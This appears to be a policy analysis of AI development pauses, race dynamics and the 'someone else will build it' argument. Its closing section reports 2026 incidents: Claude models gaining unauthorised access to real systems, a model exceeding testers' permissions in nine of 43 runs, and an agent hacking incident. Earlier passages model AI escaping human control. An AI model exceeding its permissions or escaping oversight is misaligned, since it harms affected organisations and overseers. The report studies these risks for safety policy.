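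The harder part of the proof deals with a firm that chooses to go slower than the limit. Because the firm is more eager than society, it would hold back only if it had learned something worrying or expected to learn something important soon. In either case, society also benefits from its caution, so the regulator should not push the firm up to the limit and doesn't need to know what the firm has learned.

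Among rules with this guarantee, an adaptive speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. This is useful for a technology such as AI, where firms might otherwise expect the government to change its mind. But the guarantee covers uncertainty about the firm, not mistakes in the regulator's beliefs about the technology. It also assumes that the regulator can enforce the limit, including on any foreign rivals.

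In one version of Bostrom's model, the decision-maker does not know how dangerous the finished system is and tests it repeatedly as safety research proceeds. Here too, the best plan is to decide when to launch based on the results instead of fixing a date in advance. In one scenario, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, because safe systems tend to pass early. In another, it lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. The tests in the model can identify a very dangerous system but usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

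### What a twelve-month pause could achieve

A developer with rivals can wait only as long as its lead allows. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks how much safety such a developer could gain in that time, using figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, with a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of it. Three quarters of that risk falls in the last three months. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so the leader can take up to 12 months longer than it would at full speed.

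In Gan's model, the risk comes from running an AI system, which might escape human control in any month, and from each advance to a stronger one. A pause stops the advances, but the current system stays in use. A month's pause therefore lowers the total risk only if the knowledge gained reduces later risk by more than the current system adds that month.

At the start of the 18 months, a pause easily meets this condition because the current model is fairly safe, almost all of the danger lies ahead, and a month of ordinary safety research removes about 8% of that danger. By month 16, the current model is much more dangerous and little danger remains ahead, so a pause with the usual amount of safety research would raise the total risk.

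In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40% if the developer keeps safety research at its usual 5% of computing power. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to produce the 40% figure, which the AI Futures Project had estimated as the risk under strict regulation. If the developer also moves the computing power used for capability research into safety research, the risk falls to 15%. The 15% figure is a result of the model, but it depends on the same assumed productivity.

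If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could raise the probability of catastrophe, because the developer would spend longer at every dangerous level of capability. In that case, a rule that cut capability research to 7.7% of computing power would raise the probability by about five percentage points.

Gan also calculates how productive safety research must be for a government to keep two promises, a low monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. The monthly risk limit is about 1.6% for each of three companies. Without any safety research, operating the final model would carry 57 times the permitted risk, so research would have to halve the risk almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety, so the research would take about 17 months. Development can last at most 30 months, the original 18 plus 12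 of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take more than 30 months, and no plan could keep both promises.

With a shorter lead, research would have to be more productive. If the developer could be at most seven months late, the average gap Epoch AI found between American and Chinese models, the minimum would rise from 57% to 69% of the assumed productivity. With no lead, it would be 96%. These minimums leave no computing power for building the stronger models, so a workable plan needs higher productivity.

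One plan that works with a 12-month lead requires safety research to be at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, it can keep to the original pace with an eighth of that power instead of half, and devote the rest to safety. At 69% productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 8%. But customers would receive no service for 30 months, which few companies would accept voluntarily. If the government could be confident that research was as productive as Gan assumes, a version with seven and a half months of initial research would deprive customers of only 4% of the value of five years' service.

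These results favour an early pause, while Bostrom favours a late one. In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a 12-month pause is the beginning. It moves to month nine if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge goes out of date. Even then, waiting until month nine lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%. Bostrom assumes a much larger jump in productivity once the finished system exists, and in his main version that system is harmless until someone launches it. His advice therefore better suits developers who can keep a very capable system securely contained. The escape that led OpenAI to pause in September 2026 is a reason to doubt that developers can do this.

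### Whether a pause would end

All these calculations assume that development resumes when the planned delay ends. Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that it might not. He divides past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that turned into lasting bans.

| Soon lifted | Became lasting |
|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA research (1974) | Nuclear tests above ground (1958, made a treaty in 1963) |
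| Research that makes viruses more dangerous (2014) | Human cloning |
| Some genetic screening in the United States (2013) | Editing of inheritable human genes |

Germany's moratorium on nuclear power is the clearest example of a short pause that became permanent. When the government announced it after the Fukushima accident in 2011, it was meant to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. A restriction short of a ban can have the same effect. Building nuclear plants remained legal in the United States, but Barnett notes that the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening the rules.

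He put the chance of an indefinite AI pause at between 10% and 50%. By this he meant legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. One reason is that a government might require companies to prove their systems safe, and nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is not hiding its intentions. An overhang could also make governments afraid to lift the restrictions. People who opposed AI for other reasons, such as job losses, might also campaign to keep them.

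The historical cases show that both outcomes are possible, but there are too few to estimate a probability for AI. They also differ from AI. Countries that gave up nuclear tests above ground could still test underground, and few people had a strong economic reason to clone humans. A country that broke a ban on advanced AI would gain far more. Barnett thinks that holding back AI for more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state, because computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve. The longest bans are therefore the hardest to maintain, but even a ban of ten or twenty years would deny the benefits to many people alive today.

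The danger of a permanent pause matters only if building now is better than never building. With the values of 100 and −1,000, building at a risk of 5% is worth 45. If a short pause lowered the risk to 2%, building afterwards would be worth 78. If the delay does no harm, the pause is worthwhile unless it has more than a 42% chance of becoming permanent. At a risk of 12%, building now is worse than never building, so even a permanent pause would be an improvement.

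Rivals make a permanent pause less likely. Bostrom points out that a pause by a leading developer acting alone ends when a competitor catches up. A government ban can last longer, and a strictly enforced global ban could last indefinitely, because development could not continue anywhere else. He adds that such a ban might become permanent without anyone intending it if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, because each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades.

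A fixed end date would reduce the danger of a pause becoming permanent, but it might force a launch before the system was safe. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a limited period, with inspectors checking that their largest data centres were idle. An adaptive speed limit would instead allow more development as evidence of safety accumulated. It could still become a permanent ban if the regulator demanded evidence that no test could provide.

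## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

A pause or a speed limit binds only the developers it covers. A developer that considers stopping can therefore object that its rivals will build the technology whatever it does. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. If we stop, rivals will build the technology anyway.
2. The result will be no safer without us.
3. We should judge an act by the difference it makes.
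4. So stopping gains nothing.

Suppose that a careful developer has one rival. If the careful developer stops, the rival builds the technology alone, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. If both continue, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system matters. Both also hurry. The risk is then 15% if the careful developer wins and 25% if the rival does, so the absolute risk is

0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 25% = 20%.

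The careful developer's marginal risk is zero because the absolute risk is 20% whether it stops or continues. With the earlier values of 100 for success and −1,000 for catastrophe, both choices have an expected value of −120. If neither developer built the technology, the value would be 0.

All three premises hold in this example, so stopping gains nothing, but neither does continuing. The argument removes one reason to stop without giving any reason to continue. A developer that continues needs some further reason, such as profit or a belief that its presence makes the result safer, which is a stronger claim than the second premise.

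### How fully rivals would replace the work

Replaceability is the degree to which others would do the same thing if one developer stopped. The example assumes full replacement, in which the rival builds an equally capable system just as soon. In practice, rivals might take longer, build a weaker system, or never build one.

If the careful developer's departure delayed the technology by seven months, and safety research removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, the rival's risk would fall from 20% to 18.8%. If research halved the risk each year, it would fall to 13.3%. If there were instead a one-in-ten chance that nobody would ever build the technology, the absolute risk would be 18%. In each case stopping would gain something. (As with a permanent pause, the chance that nobody builds it is an advantage only because this technology is too dangerous to be worth having.)

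The best evidence on delay concerns Chinese developers, and their measured lag depends on the tests. CAISI (2026), a US government centre that evaluates AI models, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. It was the most capable Chinese model the centre had evaluated. On the tests DeepSeek itself reported, the model looked comparable to American models that were two months old. Some of CAISI's tests are not public, so it is harder for developers to prepare a model for them.

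Open-weight models show the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and puts these models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities and 4 months overall.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the performance gap between the two countries had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026 (reported in Business Today, 2026). This is compatible with CAISI's finding, because a small difference in scores can take months to make up. The number of months is more useful for a decision about stopping.

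How long replacement would take also depends on how much followers rely on the leaders' work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could compete. It could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train its models on answers from the leaders' models, a practice called distillation.

Developers can copy a new technology quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several other developers built their own within months, some with several times less computing power. Once one developer has shown that something is possible, others can also invest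 in it with more confidence.

Distillation probably helps followers more than copying does. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it admits is patchy, that distillation lets them come close to the leaders' abilities with several times less computing power. That would offset much but not all of their disadvantage, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

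Neither method lets a follower overtake the leader. If every American developer stopped, Chinese developers could probably reach the level of the last American models about as fast as before. Beyond that level, they would have to make their own discoveries with less computing power, so the delay would grow as they advanced.

In late 2026, American companies and the US government tried to cut off some of this help. The companies made distillation harder, and a new rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) missed its November target for releasing its next flagship model, partly because of the safeguards against distillation, and the chip rule could delay the model until 2027. The sources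 also said that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to double from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

These reports suggest that Chinese developers depend on American models and chips, but not that they would give up without them. Z.AI released a smaller model that same month, which it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size. Epoch AI also thinks China is more likely to catch up in chip production over longer periods. If the United States stopped, Chinese developers would most likely take its place after a delay, which might well be longer than the present lag.

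A single American company would be much easier to replace. Its closest rivals are other American companies with similar resources and almost equally capable models. If the company stopped, those rivals could hire its researchers, rent its chips and attract its investors. The Business Times reported, for example, that data centres in Asia responded to the new chip rule by approaching American customers to replace their Chinese ones. The first premise is therefore close to true for one company, but much weaker for a government that can stop all the companies in its country.

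### Whether the result would be any safer

In the example, the second premise is true because two effects cancel. Half the time, the careful developer wins and the risk is 15% instead of 20%, which lowers the overall risk by 2.5 percentage points. The other half of the time, the rival wins after hurrying and the risk is 25%, which raises the overall risk by the same amount. If the gap in danger between the two projects were larger, or the race made them hurry less, staying in the race would make the result safer.

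A developer can point to its own safety work as evidence of the first effect, but if that is all it mentions, it leaves out the second. The second effect is harder to estimate because it depends on how the rival would have behaved without competition.

The comparison also depends on what the developer does after stopping. It could continue its safety research and share the results with its rivals, which would lower the risk of the system they built. But without frontier models of its own to study or sell, it might have less to contribute over time.

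### Judging an act by the difference it makes

The third premise is a moral claim that philosophers were debating long before anyone applied it to AI. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who thinks it would be better if his country did no research on chemical weapons. He takes a job doing it anyway, because someone else would if he didn't. Glover points out that this defence would excuse almost anything, since there is always someone willing to be a hired killer. But he thinks people who judge acts mainly by their consequences will find the defence hard to answer.

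Some versions of the defence rest on a mistake about small effects. Glover imagines 100 bandits raiding a village where each of 100 villagers has a lunch of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every villager instead. The villagers again lose all their food, but no bandit makes a noticeable difference to any one of them. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, equivalent to one whole lunch.

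The same reasoning applies to a small marginal risk. A developer that raises the probability of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point causes about eight million expected deaths. It cannot justify dismissing those deaths by pointing out that the total risk is 200 times as large.

But the bandit example does not refute the replacement argument. If one bandit had stayed at home, the villagers would have kept 100 beans, but they would have kept none if another bandit had been waiting to take his place.

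A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, rejects this reply because a full description of the scientist's act includes the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. If every scientist in that position accepted, the result would be no worse than if they had all refused. Ignoring what others will do can also be dangerous. A country threatened with nuclear weapons might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and be destroyed because it was the only one that did.

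Glover replies that the scientist probably does make a difference, through side effects. The scientist could do more useful research elsewhere. Refusing the job on principle may lead his colleagues to think less of weapons work, and taking it will make any protest he makes look hypocritical. Some of these effects build on themselves, as when each person who stops buying a currency makes others less willing to buy it. Glover admits that such effects are sometimes too small to matter, for example if the scientist is unknown, has a large family to support and can find no other work.

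A leading AI company is in a different position because investors, governments and other developers watch what it does. The side effects of its choice could therefore be larger than its direct effect on the risk. Those side effects might also be a reason to stay, if Amodei is right that a careful company can lead its rivals to be more careful.

Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, objects to the third premise. He describes George, a chemist in poor health with small children, who can't find work. George is offered a job researching chemical weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only consequences matter, George should clearly accept, since he would support his family and slow the research down. Williams thinks this reasoning leaves out the idea that people are specially responsible for what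 they do, rather than for what others do.

Williams thinks side effects would not change the answer, because George is not a public figure and other chemists have probably made up their minds. Glover replies to this kind of objection that someone who refuses to do what he finds wrong, while others suffer as a result, cares too much about his own virtue.

They disagree about whether it matters who causes a harm, in addition to how much harm there is. George's situation resembles the careful developer's, except that the developer's presence makes its rival work faster, while George's has no such effect on the other chemist. A government also has less reason than George to put its own integrity first, because its decision affects the survival of the people it represents.

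In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit still focuses on consequences but considers several people's acts together. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, because the man would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to say that neither acted wrongly. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself.

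The table applies this to five developers, with invented figures.

| Developers still building | Absolute risk | Reduction if one more stops |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0 points |
| 4 | 20% | 1 point |
| 3 | 19% | 2 points |
| 2 | 17% | 5 points |
| 1 | 12% | 12 points |
| 0 | 0% | – |

When all five developers are building, each can truthfully tell a regulator that its marginal risk is zero. A regulator who added the five answers would get zero, although the absolute risk is 20%. Each developer continues because it assumes the other four will. If four had already stopped, the fifth's marginal risk would be 12 percentage points.

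Parfit still thought replaceability can matter. In another of his examples, it takes four people to rescue 100 trapped miners, and five are available. One of the five could instead save ten other people on her own. As one of the four rescuers, she might claim a quarter of the credit, or 25 lives. But she should save the ten, because the other four will rescue the miners without her.

Together, Parfit's examples suggest that replaceability matters to what one developer should do, but does not make the joint result acceptable. If the other four will certainly continue, a developer that can make the technology safer by staying has a reason to stay. A government that can stop all five has no such reason to let them continue, because its decision determines whether the risk is 20% or zero.

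### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the United States had to decide whether to build the hydrogen bomb, which the Soviets might build anyway. Scientists expected the new weapon, then known as the "Super", to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing atomic bombs. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, met that October under J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight members present opposed such an effort.

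Six of them wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to develop it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the promise to depend on the Soviet response to a proposal that both countries renounce it. Fermi and Rabi thought the United States could very probably detect another country's test even without an agreement on inspections.

The six also replied to the argument that the Soviet Union might build a hydrogen bomb. They said that it was far from certain to succeed within ten years, and that an American project would not deter it from trying. If it used a hydrogen bomb, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a hydrogen bomb. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example and help limit war.

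This reply is consistent with the first premise. The committee thought that even if the Soviet Union built the weapon, the United States would gain little by having one too. It also believed that building the weapon would damage America's standing in the world and add to the danger for everyone.

The commission referred the question to President Truman in a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Lewis Strauss, a commissioner, argued for the weapon in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949). He thought it might be critically useful against a large enemy force, and pointed out that scientists had also called the atomic bomb unprecedented in its destructiveness. He did not expect moral objections to stop the Soviet government. On 31 January 1950, Truman ordered the work to continue.

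The United States tested its first full-scale thermonuclear device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon that used some thermonuclear fuel in August 1953 and a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Two decades later, the physicist Herbert York judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct. He argued that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and caught up soon afterwards, relying on its atomic bombs in the meantime.

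Later Soviet accounts support the first premise. A group under the physicist Igor Tamm had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948, before the American debate. Andrei Sakharov, who belonged to it, wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have persuaded Stalin to give up the weapon, and that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. The Americans may still have affected the timing. Soviet scientists reached the two-stage design only in 1954, after American tests had shown that much larger explosions were possible. They denied learning the design from the tests' fallout.

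If Sakharov was right, the committee was too hopeful about setting an example. York assumed that the Soviet Union would build the weapon, so his case for waiting does not depend on that hope. It depends on whether atomic bombs would have been a sufficient deterrent for a few years, which nobody can now test. Deterrence was at least a plausible answer to a weapon whose main danger was that a government would decide to use it. It would help much less against an AI system that escaped its developer's control, because the catastrophe could happen without any government deciding to cause it.

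## Whether the competing projects are equally dangerous

In the example of the careful developer and its rival, the absolute risk is 20% whether the careful developer stops or continues. That result depends on the example's risk figures of 15% for the careful developer when racing, 25% for the rival when racing, and 20% for the rival alone. With other figures, continuing can be clearly safer or clearly more dangerous than stopping.

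Many arguments about races assume symmetry, which means that the competing projects are alike in a stated respect. Four respects matter here.

| Respect | The projects are alike if | An argument that needs this symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Accident risk | each is equally likely to cause a catastrophe that its owner did not intend | Replacing one winner with another cannot make an accident less likely |
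| Aims | each owner would put a working system to equally good use | It does not matter who gets a safe system first |
| Judgement | each owner is equally good at telling how dangerous the projects are | Neither owner should rely on its own belief that it is the careful one |
| Position | each has the same chance of finishing first | Neither can pause without falling behind |

An argument for racing may depend on only one of the differences between projects, such as their aims, their positions in the race or their accident risk. Suppose a democracy and a dictatorship run equally dangerous AI projects, and the democracy is a year ahead. Their aims and positions differ, but an accident is equally likely whoever wins. The democracy therefore cannot justify racing by claiming that its victory would make an accident less likely, although it can still claim that it would make better use of a working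 system. If instead one of two companies is much safer than the other but neither can tell which, neither can act on the difference in accident risk.

### When staying in makes an accident less likely

Let w be the developer's chance of finishing first, a its own risk when racing, b the rival's risk when racing, and c the rival's risk when alone. If only the first system matters, staying in the race lowers the absolute risk when

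w × a + (1 − w) × b < c.

In the example, w is 50%, b is 25% and c is 20%. If the developer carries the same 25% risk as its rival, staying raises the absolute risk from 20% to 25%. If the developer carries only a 10% risk, staying lowers the absolute risk to 17.5%. Staying makes no difference if the developer carries a 15% risk, the figure in the original example.

Meeting this condition does not make the technology worth building. With the earlier values, an absolute risk of 17.5% gives an expected value of −92.5, which is still negative, though better than the −120 from leaving the rival alone.

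The same condition can be written as

w × (c − a) > (1 − w) × (b − c).

The left side is the benefit of a safer winner, and the right side is the harm from making the rival hurry. A developer that is likely to lose gets little of the benefit and causes most of the harm, so it has to be much safer than its rival to justify staying in the race.

| Chance of finishing first | Own risk below which staying helps |
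|---|---|
| 20% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 75% | 18.3% |
| 90% | 19.4% |

With a one-in-five chance of winning, even a developer whose system was perfectly safe would not lower the absolute risk. (The table assumes that the rival hurries just as much whoever is chasing it. A distant competitor would probably worry it less, which would make the condition easier to meet.)

Precautions also take time, so a and w are not independent. If the developer in the example took extra precautions that cut its own risk from 15% to 10%, the absolute risk would fall only if its chance of winning stayed above one in three. A developer that claims to be both the safest and the fastest needs to explain how it can take more precautions than its rivals without falling behind them.

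How much risk racing adds depends on how the rival would behave if left alone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence yet, but warn that it might feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. Suppose a rival would carry a 10% risk if unhurried and a 25% risk if it had to compete. A developer that also carried a 10% risk, and had an even chance of winning, would then raise the absolute risk from 10% to 17.5% by racing, even though it was much safer than the rival it had provoked.

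When the two projects are equally dangerous, a equals b, and the absolute risk is b whatever the developer's chance of winning. Staying in the race can then only add the risk from haste, unless it brings some other benefit.

By staying, a developer might make its rival safer. If the two shared their safety research and each project then carried an 18% risk, staying would lower the absolute risk from 20% to 18%, even though neither project was safer than the other. Amodei makes this kind of argument when he claims that a careful company can lead others to be careful. It holds only if the developer's good example reduces the rival's risk by more than the competition increases it.

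Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States use part of that time for extra safety work at the critical moment. But a leader that did this would be less dangerous than a rival that kept racing, so the argument depends on a difference in accident risk. Rendall and colleagues question whether that difference would appear. Aschenbrenner assumed that the American government would treat safety as an important goal, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. He also seemed to assume that China would not start a preventive war to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence first.

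Rendall and colleagues think that racing could also raise the risk of war, because it could encourage countries to hand nuclear decisions to AI systems and make each side more afraid that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. In the example where staying lowers the absolute risk from 20% to 17.5%, a 2.5-point increase in the risk of an equally catastrophic war would cancel the benefit.

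### When the winners would want different things

A developer or government may also want to win because it expects the rival to misuse the technology. The condition above leaves this out, since it counts only catastrophes. Suppose the two projects are equally dangerous, but a safe success by the rival is worth 40 instead of 100, perhaps because the rival would use the technology to control people. Staying in gives an even chance that a safe success is the one worth 100, so the average value of a safe success rises from 40 to 70. The table shows how much extra risk of catastrophe this gain would justify.

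| Risk if the rival builds alone | Highest risk at which racing is still better | Extra risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.7% | 2.7 points |
| 20% | 22.2% | 2.2 points |
| 50% | 51.4% | 1.4 points |
| 90% | 90.3% | 0.3 points |

As loss of control becomes more likely, less extra risk is worth accepting to have a good owner win instead of a bad one, because an AI system that has escaped does not serve its builder's aims. If loss of control is 90% likely, the winner's aims matter in only one case out of ten.

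Haste is also likely to do more harm when the technology is more dangerous to begin with. In the original example, it raises the rival's risk by a quarter, from 20% to 25%. That is an increase of five percentage points, more than the 2.2 that the developer's better aims would justify, so the developer should stop. If the risk from the rival alone were only 2%, the same proportional increase would add half a point, and racing would have an expected value of about 43, compared with 19 for stopping. Two people can therefore agree about how bad the rival's government is but disagree about racing because only one of them thinks AI is hard to control.

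These results change if the rival's success would be about as bad as extinction. If a safe success by the rival is valued at −1,000, stopping leads to −1,000 whether or not the rival keeps control. Racing offers some chance of a better outcome, so it has the higher expected value at any risk below 100%. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who draw a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI, and that several powers might do so at once.

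Permanent rule by a dictatorship with superintelligent AI might be that bad. But the side making the calculation could also become a dictatorship. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator within the United States. If a safe American success had even a 5% chance of ending that way, at a value of −1,000, its expected value would be 45 instead of 100, only slightly more than the 40 in the example for the rival's success.

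### Each side thinks it is the careful one

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to the whole idea of racing on behalf of the good side. He was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had defended a plan for safety-focused companies to build up a lead and use it for safety work just before AI became dangerous. Buterin found this plan much more thoughtful than an American entrepreneur's openly nationalistic call to win the race, but thought that the two "amount to basically the exact same thing". In both, people who consider themselves the good guys build a dangerous technology quickly so that the bad guys do not get it first.

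Buterin takes his main idea from one of Alexander's own earlier essays. Violence is a "symmetric weapon" because it works equally well for good and bad people, while logical debate is asymmetric, at least in good conditions, because it is easier to argue for something true. The better side has an advantage if people use only asymmetric weapons, but wins only by luck if everyone uses symmetric ones. Building AI faster is a symmetric weapon because a company can be good at it without being right about safety. Buterin also thinks that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. A rule that lets the good side race fails this test because nearly everyone believes that they are on the good side.

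A developer that wrongly believes it is safer than its rival could keep racing when stopping would lower the risk. Suppose two developers each believe they carry a 10% risk when racing, and that the other carries 25% when racing and 20% alone. Each calculates an absolute risk of 17.5% if it stays and 20% if it stops, so both stay. They cannot both be right. If each in fact carries 25%, the absolute risk is 25%, and either could have lowered it to 20% by stopping.

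The problem could get worse as more developers adopt the plan. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin expects that several safety-focused companies following it would race one another. Each might see the others' faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat, even if all sincerely wanted to protect the public.

Glover rejected the question "What if everyone did the same?" because it can ignore what other people will actually do. Buterin's objection is harder to dismiss on those grounds because he is partly predicting that others will do the same, and that each will do so partly because the others are.

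But a developer that believes it is the more careful one may be right. Suppose one of the two projects really carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and the other 25%. If the safer developer stopped because it thought nobody should trust such beliefs, it would be wrongly treating the projects as equally dangerous, and the absolute risk would rise from 17.5% to 20%.

To see how sure a developer would need to be that it is the careful one, suppose that exactly one of the two is careful, with a risk of 10% when racing and 8% when alone, while the other has the same 25% and 20% as before. If both race, the absolute risk is 17.5% either way. If a developer stops, the risk is 20% if it was the careful one and 8% if it was not. Staying is therefore safer only if the developer is at least 79% sure that it is the careful one. If its only evidence is a high opinion of itself, and its rival has an equally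 high opinion of itself, it has no reason to be more than 50% sure. At 50%, stopping gives an average risk of 14%, compared with 17.5% if both race, so it should stop.

In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander accepts that cooperation is better. His first choice is for everyone, including governments, to pause together, and his second is for the most safety-minded companies to agree on a pause among themselves. But he denies that the better side should surrender if both attempts fail. He opposes war, for example, but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, and he would like a world without nuclear weapons but does not think one country should disarm while its enemies stay armed.

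Pace offers different analogies. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a second group of citizens decides to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it managed to stop the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest them too. In another, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than those of a competitor already building one.

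The condition for staying in helps clarify two differences between the sets of analogies. In Pace's examples, the better side's project is nearly as dangerous as the one it opposes, whereas Ukraine's army does not risk killing everyone on Earth when it defends a town. Pace's analogies therefore assume a high value of a, and Alexander's a low one. The analogies also put the reader in different positions. A Ukrainian soldier cannot stop the invasion by laying down arms, but the Mexican government in Pace's story can act against both groups. Someone could consistently agree with Alexander about what one company should do and with Pace about what a government should allow.

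Buterin's objection is strongest against a rule that lets every developer judge its own case. It is weaker against a rule that lets a developer continue only if independent evaluators, using the same tests for everyone, find it substantially safer than whoever would replace it. Most developers could not meet that standard just by believing they are safer. Such a rule would be useful only if evaluators could measure these differences in safety.

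### Evidence on differences between developers

Independent ratings find differences in companies' safety practices. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that, on a scale from 0 to 4, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Among the lowest-rated companies, xAI scored 0.65 and DeepSeek 0.47, according to MITSMR Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

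Which gap in scores matters depends on who is deciding. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be the companies most likely to take its place at the frontier, and their scores are fairly close to its own. Its lead over DeepSeek would matter less, because DeepSeek is less likely to finish first. A US government considering whether to stop every American company would have to compare those companies with Chinese ones, and the measured difference between them is much larger. That comparison would not favour every American company, though, since xAI failed as well.

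These scores are not probabilities, and nobody knows whether a 0.4-point difference corresponds to a large difference in catastrophic risk or none. eWeek notes that the scores also don't certify how safely any particular model performs. No company got more than a C− for its preparations for threats to humanity's survival, the category that least impressed the experts and the one closest to the risks in the condition. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

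A high rating can also miss serious failures. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company left those filters off for contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic published the details in a risk report on 14 August, after the index had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

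Several incidents in 2026 provide evidence of what AI systems did, rather than what companies promised. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) discussed a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as well as patterns across the industry. Painter is president of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks.

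Anthropic had similar problems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model exceeded the testers' permissions in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and that the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off.

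The number of known incidents is a poor way to compare companies, because it depends on how hard each company looks for them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of model activity and found three of the four cases. It discovered the fourth only after finding records that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to a total of about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report. The safety index has the opposite bias, because it gives credit for openness. A fair comparison would put every company's models through the same tests under the same conditions, but the result of nine runs out of 43 is for only one model.

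The incidents at least make it hard to believe that any leading developer has solved the problem of control. They also led to similar responses from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both reported slowing down part of their training to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

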